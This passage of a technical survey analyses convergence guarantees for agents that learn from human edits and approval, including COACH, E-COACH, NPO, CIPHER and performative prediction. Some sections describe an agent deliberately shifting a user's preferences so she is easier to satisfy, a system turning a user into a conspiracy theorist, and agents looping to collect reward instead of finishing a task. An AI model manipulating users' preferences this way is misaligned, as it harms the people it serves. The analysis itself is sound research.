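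Her corrections shrink to zero and the drafts settle, just as they would if the agent had learned what she originally wanted. But the length they settle at now depends on the first draft. If the agent had started at 400 words, the draft and her target would have met at 333. They can settle at any length, because neither the draft nor her target changes once the two match.

If the agent's steps shrink over time, the user can end up doing most of the moving. With steps of 0.1/n, which meet both Robbins-Monro conditions, instead of a constant 0.1, the agent slows down while the user continues to adapt at the same rate. In total, the agent covers the share 1 − b^(0.1/(1−b)) of the initial gap, which is 27 per cent at b = 0.05. The drafts settle at 227 words, and the user has moved 73 words of the 100-word gap.

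However, steps of 1/n do too, and they lead to about 296 words. The agent adopts the whole first edit and gets to 300 before the user has had time to adapt. The outcome depends on how fast the agent learns at the beginning compared with how fast she adapts, and the step-size conditions don't restrict that. A designer can avoid most of the problem by asking the user what length she wants and starting there.

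When the step is constant, the random error in each edit slightly changes the otherwise fixed sum, and so shifts the length at which the agent and the user would meet. With a = 0.1, b = 0.05 and a scatter of 30 words, one edit typically moves this meeting point by one word. Nothing corrects these shifts, so the meeting point wanders by about 10 words in 100 edits and 32 words in 1,000, and the drafts and the user's preference move with it.

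This assumes that she keeps no trace of her original preference. Suppose instead that her target also moves 1 per cent of the way back to 300 words each round, perhaps because her readers keep asking for the missing details. The agent then eventually reaches 300 words, the only rest point. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the remaining error halves about every 106 edits. If the agent's steps shrink over time, she behaves in the long run like a user whose edits close only a sixth of the gap between each draft and 300 words, which makes learning with steps of 1/n extremely slow.

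The designer can look for adaptation in the edited versions. A full edit shows the user's target at that moment, so edited lengths that drift from 300 towards 267 words suggest that her target is moving. An outside change or anchoring could cause the same drift. The occasional draft of a different length that reveals anchoring also distinguishes it from adaptation, because a user who has adapted over many weeks will edit that draft to about her current target. To distinguish adaptation from an outside change, the designer can start similar users at different lengths. If their targets move in different directions, towards their own drafts, the drafts are probably the cause.

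### Stable points and optimal points

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate, and thereby makes default more likely. They write D(x) for the distribution of data that results from using the setting x. The loss ℓ(Z; x) measures how badly the setting x does on a piece of data Z. There are then two ways to define a good setting:

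stable: x_S minimizes E[ℓ(Z; x)] over x, with Z drawn from D(x_S);

optimal: x_O minimizes E[ℓ(Z; x)] over x, with Z drawn from D(x).

A stable setting has the lowest loss of any setting on the data it produces, so retraining on that data would not change it. An optimal setting has the lowest loss when each setting is judged on the data that setting would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, a forecaster announces heads with probability 0.5 + q, and the true probability becomes 0.55 + 0.4q. The forecast is stable at q = 0.083, where the coin comes up heads as often as announced, 58.3 per cent of the time. Squared error is lowest at q = 0.25, where the forecaster announces 75 per cent although the coin comes up heads only 65 per cent of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable,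 which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

The correction loop tends toward stable points, where the expected correction is zero. Suppose a user who sees drafts of x words wants 300 + ½(x − 300) words. She wants 250 words when the drafts have 200, and 300 when they have 300. The expected correction is ½(300 − x), so the loop settles at 300 words. Now suppose her edits also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the draft's length. An agent that minimizes her average squared correction would then write drafts of about 288 words. These are slightly too short, since she wants 294 and adds 6 words on average, but her edits vary less than they would at 300.

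Retraining does not always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues consider a designer who repeatedly collects data under the current setting and then switches to the setting that fits those data best. They assume that the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β, that the loss curves upwards with strength at least γ, and that changing the setting by some amount moves the data by at most ε times that amount. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two settings by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to a single stable point whenever ε < γ/β.

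For full edits and a squared loss, β/γ is 1, so convergence requires the user's target to move by less than one word for each word of change in the drafts. With ε = ½, the drafts go from 200 to 250 to 275 words and approach 300. If a user with ε = 1 wants 400 words when she gets 200 and 200 when she gets 400, the drafts alternate between those lengths for ever. Small steps would solve this, because her average correction is always towards 300. They wouldn't help with a user who always wants 10 words more than she gets, because she also has ε = 1 but has no stable point.

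Collecting a large sample for every setting takes many edits. In 2020, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues developed stochastic algorithms for performative prediction, and Cutler and colleagues extended their own tracking bounds to problems where the data change with both time and the learner's decisions. In this work, the learner uses one piece of data at a time, as the correction loop does. Each correction is biased because it reflects what the user wants after reacting to the current draft. At 200 words, the correction is +50 words, although the stable point is 100 words away. This bias shrinks in proportion to the distance from the stable point, so the learner can still follow that point.

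Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The points are therefore close together when the data react weakly (small ε) and the loss curves strongly (large γ). When the data react strongly, the bound allows a large gap, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal. In the coin example, the optimal q is three times the stable one.

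The theory also assumes that the same setting always produces the same data, whatever the learner did before. The user who gradually gets used to her drafts violates this assumption, since her reaction to 267 words depends on what she has been reading for the past month. If her drafts stayed at one length for long enough, that length would become her target. Her long-run reaction therefore has ε = 1, just outside the theorem's range, and every length is stable.

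### Which preference should count

The user originally wanted 300 words but is satisfied when the drafts settle at 267. Whether the agent has matched her preference depends on whether her original or her adapted preference counts. One reason to count the original is that the agent did not cause it. If the adapted preference always counted, an agent could match any adaptable user by learning slowly and waiting for her to give in. But she is reading the summaries now, and an agent that insisted on 300 words would be overruling her present wishes for a preference she no longer holds.

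*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this disagreement with a model in which a person's reward function, their way of valuing outcomes, can change over time and the AI can influence it. The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He initially values this at −100, but afterwards he values further conspiracy content at +100 each time. The best policy according to his original reward function is never to show him such content, but according to his later one it is always to show it.

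They compare eight objectives for an AI in such situations and find problems with all of them.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown |
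| Natural shifts | The ones the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's right now, with no planning ahead | Can still favour influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
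| Privileged reward | One chosen set of preferences | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The real-time objective serves people as they are, but it can still reward an agent for changing what they want. Suppose the summary agent's user adapts at b = 0.05, and her edits scatter by a tenth of the length she wants. An agent that minimizes her total squared corrections over a long period can lower that total by making her want shorter summaries, which are easier to get right. If it writes every draft 20 words shorter than she wants, her target falls by one word a round, from 300 to 200 words in 100 rounds. By about round 127, the savings from her shorter target offset the extra corrections caused by the short drafts. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for people who have two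 possible reward functions and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second allows a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

The plain correction loop doesn't plan, so it has no such incentive. It moves the user's preferred length from 300 to 267 words only because it starts at 200 and learns slowly. The loop and a planner can do the same harm to a user who would have rejected the change. Faster learning reduces that harm in the loop, but a more capable planner would be better at causing it.

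Holding the agent to the person's initial preference does not avoid all these problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Serving the initial preference can also change it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now wants to stop.

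The last objective in the table requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the user could have. Among the policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues look for one that no other policy improves on under all of those preferences. Suppose the user's target could end up anywhere between 200 and 300 words, and writing a summary herself is as much work as a 150-word edit. Any fixed length from 150 to 350 words is then at least as good as having no agent, whichever target she has. Every length from 200 to 300 words also meets the second requirement, because changing it would make the summary worse for at least one possible target. The objective therefore rules out very bad drafts but gives no reason to choose 267 words over 300, or the reverse.

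People sometimes use a system because they want it to influence them, as with tutoring and therapy. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) model a doctor whose beliefs improve as she works repeatedly with an algorithm. The algorithm chooses which tests she sees, and she makes the prediction. In their example, three test results should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. She overrates the first test so much that her initial prediction is better without it, with a mean squared error of 0.0925 instead of 0.2525.

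An algorithm that adapts to her current beliefs would therefore withhold the most informative test. If she learns a test's true weight after using it once, withholding this test would keep her error at 0.09 forever, whereas showing her all three tests would reduce it to zero from the second prediction on. Over three or more predictions, her total error would be lower if she saw all three. Refusing to influence her would leave her worse at her job, by a standard she presumably accepts.

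The summary user's move to 267 words could be the same kind of learning. She may have asked for 300 words out of habit and found, after reading shorter drafts, that they contain everything her colleagues need. Or she may have got used to summaries that leave out caveats and forgotten to look for them. The drafts, the edits and the final length could be identical in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Noti and colleagues likewise see no formal distinction between simplifying information to suit someone's understanding and manipulating that person.

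One test is to ask the user whether she endorses the change, but the change may have shaped her answer. Bob, for example, would endorse becoming a conspiracy theorist once he was one. Her answer is more informative if she first sees what the shorter drafts leave out and learns that her preference has moved towards them. Asking her beforehand what kinds of change she would welcome also helps, although she can't foresee everything she might learn.

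The doctor's case is easier because her aim stays the same when her beliefs change, and the accuracy of her predictions shows which set of beliefs serves that aim better. A designer can sometimes find such an aim for the summary user too. If the user wants her colleagues to understand the reports, the designer can give some of them 267-word summaries and others 300-word ones, then test what they understood. If the user just enjoys shorter summaries now, the designer has nothing comparable to measure, and someone has to decide whether her earlier or present preference should guide the agent.

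## Convergence theorems for agents trained by human approval and disapproval

Several papers claim to prove that an agent can learn what a person wants from approval and disapproval alone. This feedback doesn't show whether to go longer or shorter, so the agent has to try different lengths and make the ones the user approves of more likely. Its policy is therefore a probability distribution over lengths, and the theorems are about what that distribution converges to.

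### The policy-gradient argument for COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for people who judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour. The name stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they were. In COACH, a human trainer takes over from the critic. Her feedback f stands in for the *advantage* of action a in situation s,

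A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the policy's average.

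Two methods share the acronym COACH. In MacGlashan and colleagues' method, a person only grades an agent's actions. In Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, a robotics method that Pérez-Dattari and colleagues extended to neural networks, the person tells the robot which way to change an action, for example to steer further left. A theorem about one method therefore does not apply to the other.

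Suppose the summary agent writes 300 words with probability p and 200 words otherwise. The user values a 300-word draft at 10 points and a 200-word draft at 4. The average value of a draft is then 4 + 6p, so the advantage is 6(1 − p) for a 300-word draft and −6p for a 200-word draft.

To see how such feedback can improve a policy, write w for the policy's adjustable weights and π(s, a) for the probability of action a in situation s. A small change in w affects the total value V(s₀) from the starting situation s₀ in two ways. It changes the probabilities of the immediate actions, and it changes the value of every situation that follows. Working through the later situations one by one gives

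∇V(s₀) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_a ∇π(s_t, a)Q(s_t, a)],

where ∇ is the slope with respect to w and s_t is the situation after t steps. This is the policy gradient, the direction in which the total value rises fastest. The agent can't compute it, but it can estimate it from the actions it happens to take. Common actions come up more often than rare ones, so the agent divides by their probability to compensate:

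w ← w + αf∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).

Here α is the learning rate, or step size. If f equals Q(s, a) on average and step t of a run gets the weight γ^t, the expected update points along the policy gradient.

The feedback can also be the advantage, because subtracting the same amount from the feedback for every action in a situation leaves the expected update unchanged. The update doesn't change because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so their slopes sum to zero. A user can therefore be stricter about reports than emails, taking five points off every report, and still teach the agent the same thing about reports.

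In the example, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The ratio ∇π/π is then 1 − p for a 300-word draft and −p for a 200-word draft, so the expected update, leaving out α, is

p × 6(1 − p) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−6p) × (−p) = 6p(1 − p).

This is exactly the slope of 4 + 6p with respect to w. It is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the agent learns to write 300 words.

### What the argument for COACH leaves out

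MacGlashan and colleagues write that convergence to a local optimum "follows trivially" if the trainer's feedback has this form. But convergence requires more than an expected update along the gradient. The standard result, which Nota and Thomas (2019) summarize in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, also requires a total value that is smooth and bounded above, suitable step sizes, and noise that averages zero given the past. The gradient then tends to zero, and any finite setting to which the weights keep returning has zero gradient. Such a setting may be a local optimum far from the best policy, as with the 150-word rest point, or a saddle point, from which some changes would still improve the policy.

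The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues actually ran has a constant learning rate, which violates the Robbins-Monro condition that the squared learning rates have a finite sum. It can still converge in some cases. With exact advantage feedback in the example above, praise for a 300-word draft and criticism of a 200-word draft both raise w, so p approaches 1 at any constant rate. But if the agent draws each length from a bell curve with an adjustable mean, a constant rate keeps that mean varying around 300 words.

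The assumption about the trainer is more demanding. Q(s, a) depends on everything the agent will do after the action, so the trainer has to judge long-run consequences under a policy she cannot see. Suppose the agent writes an outline and then fills it in. The trainer values a full outline filled in concisely at 10 points, a full outline filled in at length at 0, and any summary based on a short outline at 5. The agent currently writes concisely only 20 per cent of the time, so a full outline is worth 2 points on average and its advantage is negative. The theorem requires her to disapprove of the outline she ultimately wants, and to start approving of it once the agent writes concisely more than half of the time. A trainer who approves of the full outline from the start is behaving sensibly but violates the assumption.

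MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent to give exact advantage feedback. In practice, they say, trainers estimate the agent's policy by watching it. Their virtual-dog experiment suggests that people don't give exact advantage feedback even in a simple task. When the dog always took a detour, the detour had zero advantage over its usual behaviour, but participants still punished the dog.

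MacGlashan and colleagues tested three algorithms in a simulated grid world, where a program gave feedback equal to the exact advantage under the agent's current policy, as COACH assumes. They report that COACH learned best with this feedback. TAMER, which treats feedback as a fixed score for each action, failed to improve in 29 per cent of runs.

They also trained a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. One of the researchers gave the feedback by pressing buttons worth +1, +4 or −1. The robot acted every 33 milliseconds, so the program kept an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that lets one press count towards all of them. For presses worth +1 or −1, the trace halved about every half second. For +4, it halved in just under four minutes, so a single press credited nearly everything the robot had done in the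 session. The tests show that a skilled trainer can teach this way, but the convergence argument doesn't cover eligibility traces or feedback limited to three fixed values.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) replaces the advantage with −1, 0 or 1, which guides only the direction of each update. Leaving out the advantage's size can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose that nine out of ten summaries in a new drafting style are 1 point better than usual, but the tenth omits a vital finding and is 50 points worse. The style's average advantage is −4.1. If the user clicks +1 for better and −1 for worse, the style's average feedback is +0.8, so the agent adopts it.

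### Advantage feedback averages zero under every policy

An action's advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s). V(s) is defined as the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy takes in state s, so the average advantage of those actions is always zero. The table shows this for the agent that chooses between 200 and 300 words.

| Share of drafts with 300 words | Feedback on a 300-word draft | Feedback on a 200-word draft | Average feedback | Expected update, leaving out α |
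|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +5.94 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 50% | +3 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 99% | +0.06 | −5.94 | 0 | 0.06 |

The average feedback doesn't show whether a policy is good. It can already be zero on the first day of training, and a nonzero average may only mean that the user is strict or generous, which has no effect on the expected update.

Learning stops when the average of f∇π/π is zero. Because ∇π/π averages zero in every situation, the feedback is then uncorrelated with ∇π/π. The correlation can be zero because no small change would improve the policy, but it can also be nearly zero because the agent hardly ever tries anything but its usual action. In the table, the expected update is equally small for an agent that is wrong 99 per cent of the time and one that is right 99 per cent of the time. With a step size of 0.05, the first agent needs roughly 400 drafts before it writes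 300 words half of the time.

The size of the feedback is no more reliable than its average as a measure of how good a policy is. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that once a policy is optimal, all advantage feedback is zero or negative. If 300 words is the optimal length, an agent that always writes 300 words therefore gets feedback of zero on every draft. But an agent that always writes 200 words also gets zero, because each draft is exactly as good as that agent's average.

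Feedback on rare alternatives does distinguish them. If the agent that writes 200 words occasionally tries 300, the user gives that draft nearly 6 points. As MacGlashan and colleagues note, switching to the action with the highest advantage always improves a policy that is not yet optimal. A designer can therefore test a policy by trying actions it rarely takes and checking whether any of them receives positive feedback on average. With exact advantage feedback, a policy is optimal if no action in any situation receives positive feedback on average.

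### E-COACH and the missing discount

In the policy gradient, step t of a run has the weight γ^t, but COACH gives every step the same weight. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, restore the factor in a variant called E-COACH, or episodic COACH. It divides learning into episodes and keeps a trace e, the sum of ∇π/π over all actions since the episode began. Each piece of feedback changes the weights by

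w ← w + αγ^t e f.

They claim that the algorithm converges for three kinds of feedback:

- Reward feedback is the immediate value of a step, without its consequences.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the trainer would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the agent's current policy, as in COACH.

With reward feedback, the trace credits each action with all later rewards, whose discounted sum is Q(s, a) on average. With advantage feedback, the later advantages average zero, so only the action's own advantage remains. Both lead to the policy gradient. For policy feedback, the argument is that if each feedback value of 1 is treated as a reward, the trainer's own policy would collect the most reward.

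The average feedback means something different in each case. Under policy feedback, it is the share of actions that match the trainer's, so an average of zero would mean that the agent is always wrong. A designer who doesn't know which kind of feedback a user gives therefore can't interpret the average. Shah and colleagues also mention behavioural evidence that people don't typically give one-step rewards.

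Shah and colleagues argue against the original COACH using a task with five states. An agent that starts in the middle can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for an immediate 10. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. They say COACH ignores the discount, so it compares 14 with 10 and goes left even at γ = 0.5, where going left is worth only 9.

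This example doesn't show why the factor γ^t is necessary. Only one choice matters in it, and COACH can discount later rewards by letting its trace fade. If the trace halves at every step, COACH compares 9 with 10 and correctly goes right.

Nota and Thomas give an example in which omitting the factor γ^t changes what the agent learns. The agent makes two choices and picks option A with the same probability p each time. At the first choice, A earns 1 point and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 points but leads to a gain of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Option A is better whether one counts only the first reward or adds up all of them. If γ is 0, the feedback on each choice reflects only its immediate reward. The policy gradient then includes only the first choice and equals 2p(1 − p), which favours A. Without the factor γ^t, the second choice adds −4p(1 − p) and reverses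 the direction, so the agent learns to choose B every time, which is the worst policy by both standards.

COACH makes the same expected update if the trainer gives exact advantage feedback, each response counts only towards the latest action, and the steps are small. Shah and colleagues write that COACH should converge under advantage feedback. In this example it does, but to the worst available policy, because it must use the same setting in two situations, as when the summary agent can't tell emails from reports. Nota and Thomas note that such sharing is common in neural networks and that similar examples exist even when γ is 0.99 or more, if episodes are long.

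They also prove that the update without γ^t need not be the slope of any score. Suppose one weight sets the probability p₁ that the agent gets to a second choice, and another sets the probability p₂ that it then earns a point. The expected updates are γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂ for the first weight and p₁p₂(1 − p₂) for the second. If both were slopes of one score, changing the second weight would affect the first update exactly as much as changing the first weight affects the second. The two effects differ by a factor of γ, so the usual argument that the score rises along the whole path doesn't apply.

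Designers have a practical reason to omit the factor anyway. With it, at γ = 0.99 and one action every 33 milliseconds, a button press 15 seconds into an episode would have only 1 per cent of the weight of a press at the start. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library omit the factor, and they consider it an open question why such methods often work well. In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, Nota (2022) proves that the standard guarantees hold again, for the undiscounted total, if γ rises slowly towards 1 as the learning rate falls. But with human advantage feedback, the trainer discounts the future in her own judgment, and the designer cannot adjust that. The designer of E-COACH also has to guess her discount factor, because the theorem assumes that the algorithm uses the same one.

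### Gaps in the E-COACH proofs

E-COACH changes its weights after every step, so its policy changes during an episode. But the proofs take expectations under one fixed policy for the whole episode. They also omit α to simplify the calculation and state no step-size condition. Shah and colleagues rely on earlier work on policy-gradient methods to conclude that E-COACH converges to local optima or saddle points.

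A designer can close the first gap by storing the updates and applying them when the episode ends. Alternatively, the designer can shrink the step sizes according to the Robbins-Monro conditions. If episodes have a maximum length and the individual updates are bounded, the policy changes within an episode by an amount proportional to the step size. The resulting bias, multiplied by the step size, is proportional to the square of the step size. These squares have a finite sum, so Dvoretzky's extension allows this kind of bias.

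The theorem on policy feedback has a more serious problem. Its proof assumes that E-COACH gets close to a policy that collects the most points, although the earlier theorem guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point. The proof also adds up the points over an endless run, which matters if a task ends when the agent completes it.

Suppose the summary agent has to add a missing finding to a draft and then cut the text to 300 words, after which the session ends. The user gives 1 point for each step she would have taken and 0 for any other. Completing the task earns 1 + γ points, or 1.9 at γ = 0.9. If the agent alternately adds and deletes the finding forever, it earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ..., or about 5.3 points, so the policy that earns the most points is not the one the user intends.

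MacGlashan and colleagues saw this behaviour in their grid world. When they rewarded each correct action, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, performed badly because it learned to avoid ending the trial. But in Shah and colleagues' tests on a 10 × 10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three kinds of simulated feedback.

The full trace also makes learning sensitive to how strict or generous a user is. If a user adds a point to every grade, the extra points cancel out when feedback counts only towards the latest action. In E-COACH they also count towards earlier actions, so an action that prolongs the session appears better than it is. A user who adds a point only for reports would end up rewarding any action that leads to more reports.

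### What NPO's scores converge to

Gaikwad and Doke make a simpler claim about NPO, which recommends data-centre repairs. After each response y (1 for a like, 0 for an override), NPO moves its score R a fraction η of the way towards y, where the learning rate η "is fixed or decays slowly". They assume that operators' preferences are stationary, that feedback arrives at every step, and that the noise in it is bounded and averages zero. They claim that R tends to E[y], the average response, and that the loss |y − R| tends to zero.

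The second part is false unless operators always respond in the same way. Suppose they like a recommendation 90 per cent of the time and override it otherwise. If the score settles at 0.9, the loss is 0.1 after each like and 0.9 after each override, so the mean loss is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

More feedback can't reduce this, because it comes from variation in the responses. A score of 1, the median response, would lower the mean loss to 0.1.

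The main text of the paper defines the loss differently, as 1 for an override, 0.5 for a neutral response and 0 for a like. This version does not depend on the score. If 90 per cent of responses are likes and the rest are overrides, it averages 0.1, and it can fall only if the system makes different recommendations. The paper's second theorem, about the component that decides when to retrain, assumes that the loss tends to zero. The third assumes an inequality that already implies that the loss falls in every round.

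The first part of the claim is also false with a fixed learning rate. The responses in the example have a variance of 0.09, so at η = 0.1 the score's long-run variance is 0.1 × 0.09/1.9, and its standard deviation is about 0.07. The score's average tends to 0.9, but the score keeps fluctuating around that value. Requiring that the rate "decays slowly" is not sufficient either, since a rate that falls slowly from 0.2 towards 0.1 still leaves the score varying.

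This variation affects what operators see, because NPO shows a recommendation only if its score exceeds a threshold. A separate part of the program picks the threshold from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Two overrides in a row lower a score from 0.9 to 0.73. If the threshold is 0.8, operators then stop seeing a recommendation that they like nine times out of ten, and they can't respond to it again until the program picks a lower threshold. While the recommendation is hidden, the theorem's assumption that feedback arrives at every step is false.

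Skipped recommendations can disappear permanently. When operators give no judgment, NPO sets the label y to a value between 0.2 and 0.4. If y is 0.3 and η = 0.1, eleven skips in a row lower a score from 0.9 to 0.49, which is below every threshold. Even a recommendation that nobody has ever overridden can disappear if operators like it a quarter of the time and skip it otherwise, because its average label is then 0.475.

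The low label for a skip may come from confusing the loss scale with the label scale. For likes, overrides and neutral responses, the label is 1 minus the loss given in the main text. The loss for a skip is between 0.2 and 0.4, so by the same rule its label should be between 0.6 and 0.8, but the paper uses 0.2 to 0.4 for both. Leaving the score unchanged after a skip would be simpler and would not treat the skip as an opinion.

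Gaikwad and Doke's evidence of convergence comes from simulation, where a program compares NPO's score with a hidden correct score and usually returns a like when the two are close. If the simulated scores follow the published rule, this creates another problem. A like moves NPO's score towards 1 even when the score is already correct, for example at 0.6. Because the response depends on the score, the average response is not a fixed number that the score could approach.

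In 12 months of production, operators overrode 16 of NPO's recommendations, less than 1 per cent of the total. Gaikwad and Doke report that NPO cut the time needed to resolve performance problems by a third. These results suggest the system is useful, but they don't test the theorem. NPO scores each situation separately, so 16 overrides can lower at most 16 scores. Estimating a 90 per cent approval rate for one situation with a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 36 likes or overrides in that situation. The override rate could also be low because operators skip most recommendations.

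A corrected theorem would keep the score rule but use step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions separately for each situation. It would exclude skips and require the system to keep showing every recommendation occasionally, even those with low scores. If the remaining responses to a recommendation are independent and come from one fixed distribution, its score converges to their average with probability 1. When operators respond only with likes and overrides and approve a fraction q of the time, the mean loss tends to 2q(1 − q). The designer should then measure the difference between each score and the observed approval rate, because that difference does tend to zero. But a score of 0.9 predicts only how often operators will approve of the recommended repair, and they may still prefer another repair the system never suggests.

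## Guarantees for edits and directional corrections

Some methods of learning from corrections have guarantees that don't rely on the Robbins-Monro theorem. Some bound the total amount by which the agent's outputs fall short of the best ones. Others ensure that each correction brings the agent closer to what the person wants, or narrows down what that could be. These guarantees replace the pointing condition with other assumptions about the person, and some of those assumptions exclude people whom the theorem covers.

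### Regret, the accumulated shortfall

*Regret* is how far an agent's outputs fall short of the best available ones in total. Suppose the summary agent's shortfall on each draft is the draft's distance from 300 words. An agent that settles at 270 words adds 30 words of regret per draft, or 3,000 after 100 drafts and 300,000 after 10,000. With full edits and steps of 1/n, the typical error shrinks like 1/√n, so regret after T drafts grows about as fast as √T. It is about 540 words after 100 drafts and 4,900 after 10,000, so the average shortfall per draft falls from 5.4 words to 0.5.

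If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall tends to zero, which is weaker than convergence. An agent that writes 200 words in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the preferred 300 words otherwise, has a regret of about 100√T but never stops producing bad drafts. Unlike a limit, however, a regret bound can apply to a finite number of rounds, and it counts the bad drafts the user has to fix along the way.

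### Edit distance as a cost

Gao and colleagues judge an agent by how much the user edits its drafts. They measure this as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn each draft into the edited version. The agent should minimize the total over all rounds. In their framework, PRELUDE, the agent does this by inferring a description of the user's preference from past edits.

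Their algorithm for this, CIPHER, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. After a substantial edit, it prompts the model to infer which preference would explain the change, and stores the answer, such as "bullet points", with the document. For a new document, it looks up the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user hardly changes a draft, CIPHER stores the description it just used. It therefore treats that description as correct even when she leaves the draft alone because editing isn't worth the effort.

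For comparison, an "oracle" agent received the simulated user's true preference in every round. Over 200 summaries, the user made 48,269 tokens of edits with an agent that didn't learn, 32,974 with CIPHER and 6,573 with the oracle. The regret per summary, or the editing beyond what the oracle needed, was 208 tokens without learning and 132 with CIPHER. CIPHER did better on emails, where its best version reduced the total from 31,103 tokens to 8,391, compared with 1,851 for the oracle. Two methods that inferred a single preference for all documents led to more editing of summaries than no learning, because the simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document.

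In one test, three people edited outputs from CIPHER and the oracle. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. But the researchers told the participants which preference to apply, so the test doesn't show whether people's edits normally reflect their own preferences.

A low edit cost doesn't show a match with those preferences either, since the user who only cuts drafts makes no edits to one of 250 words.

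### A theory of repeated edits

CIPHER's support is experimental. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, say they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits and set out to provide one. They describe the user by the probability q(y′ | y) that she turns draft y into version y′. Their main assumption, the *balance equation*, links these probabilities to an optimal policy π*:

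q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

If π* produces 300-word responses nine times as often as 200-word ones, the user must be nine times as likely to turn a 200-word draft into a 300-word one as the reverse. Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, the user produces the single best response with probability at least γ > 0.

Suppose every draft is either 200 or 300 words long. The user lengthens 45 per cent of short drafts and shortens 5 per cent of long ones, so π* writes 300 words 90 per cent of the time. If an agent always writes 200 words, 45 per cent of the edited versions have 300 words. If the agent then repeatedly learns to imitate the edited versions and the user edits its new drafts, the share of edited versions with 300 words rises to 67.5 per cent, then 79 per cent, then 84 per cent. Each round halves the gap to 90 per cent.

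Misra and colleagues prove that this *contraction* occurs whenever their assumption holds. Each round of editing multiplies the distance between the current policy and π* by at most 1 − γ. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. An edit produces the best response with probability γ whatever the draft was, so at most a fraction 1 − γ of the difference between two sets of drafts remains after editing.

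More edits of the same old drafts would not have the same effect. In the example, an agent that imitates edits of 200-word drafts never writes 300 words more than 45 per cent of the time. Misra and colleagues' online algorithm therefore works in epochs. It keeps one policy for a whole epoch, trains a new policy to imitate the edited versions, and then collects edits of the new policy's drafts. Epoch e requires

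2 ln(|Π|/δ) / (1 − γ)^(2e)

edits, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent and δ is the permitted probability of failure, which is slightly smaller in each epoch. The epochs get longer so that the sampling error shrinks along with the distance to π*. Regret then grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs no Robbins-Monro step sizes because the growing epochs average out the noise.

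The guarantee requires an enormous number of edits for a language model. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each can represent up to 2 to the power of 128 billion policies. With γ = 0.45, the first epoch would need about 600 billion edits. Real training may succeed with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

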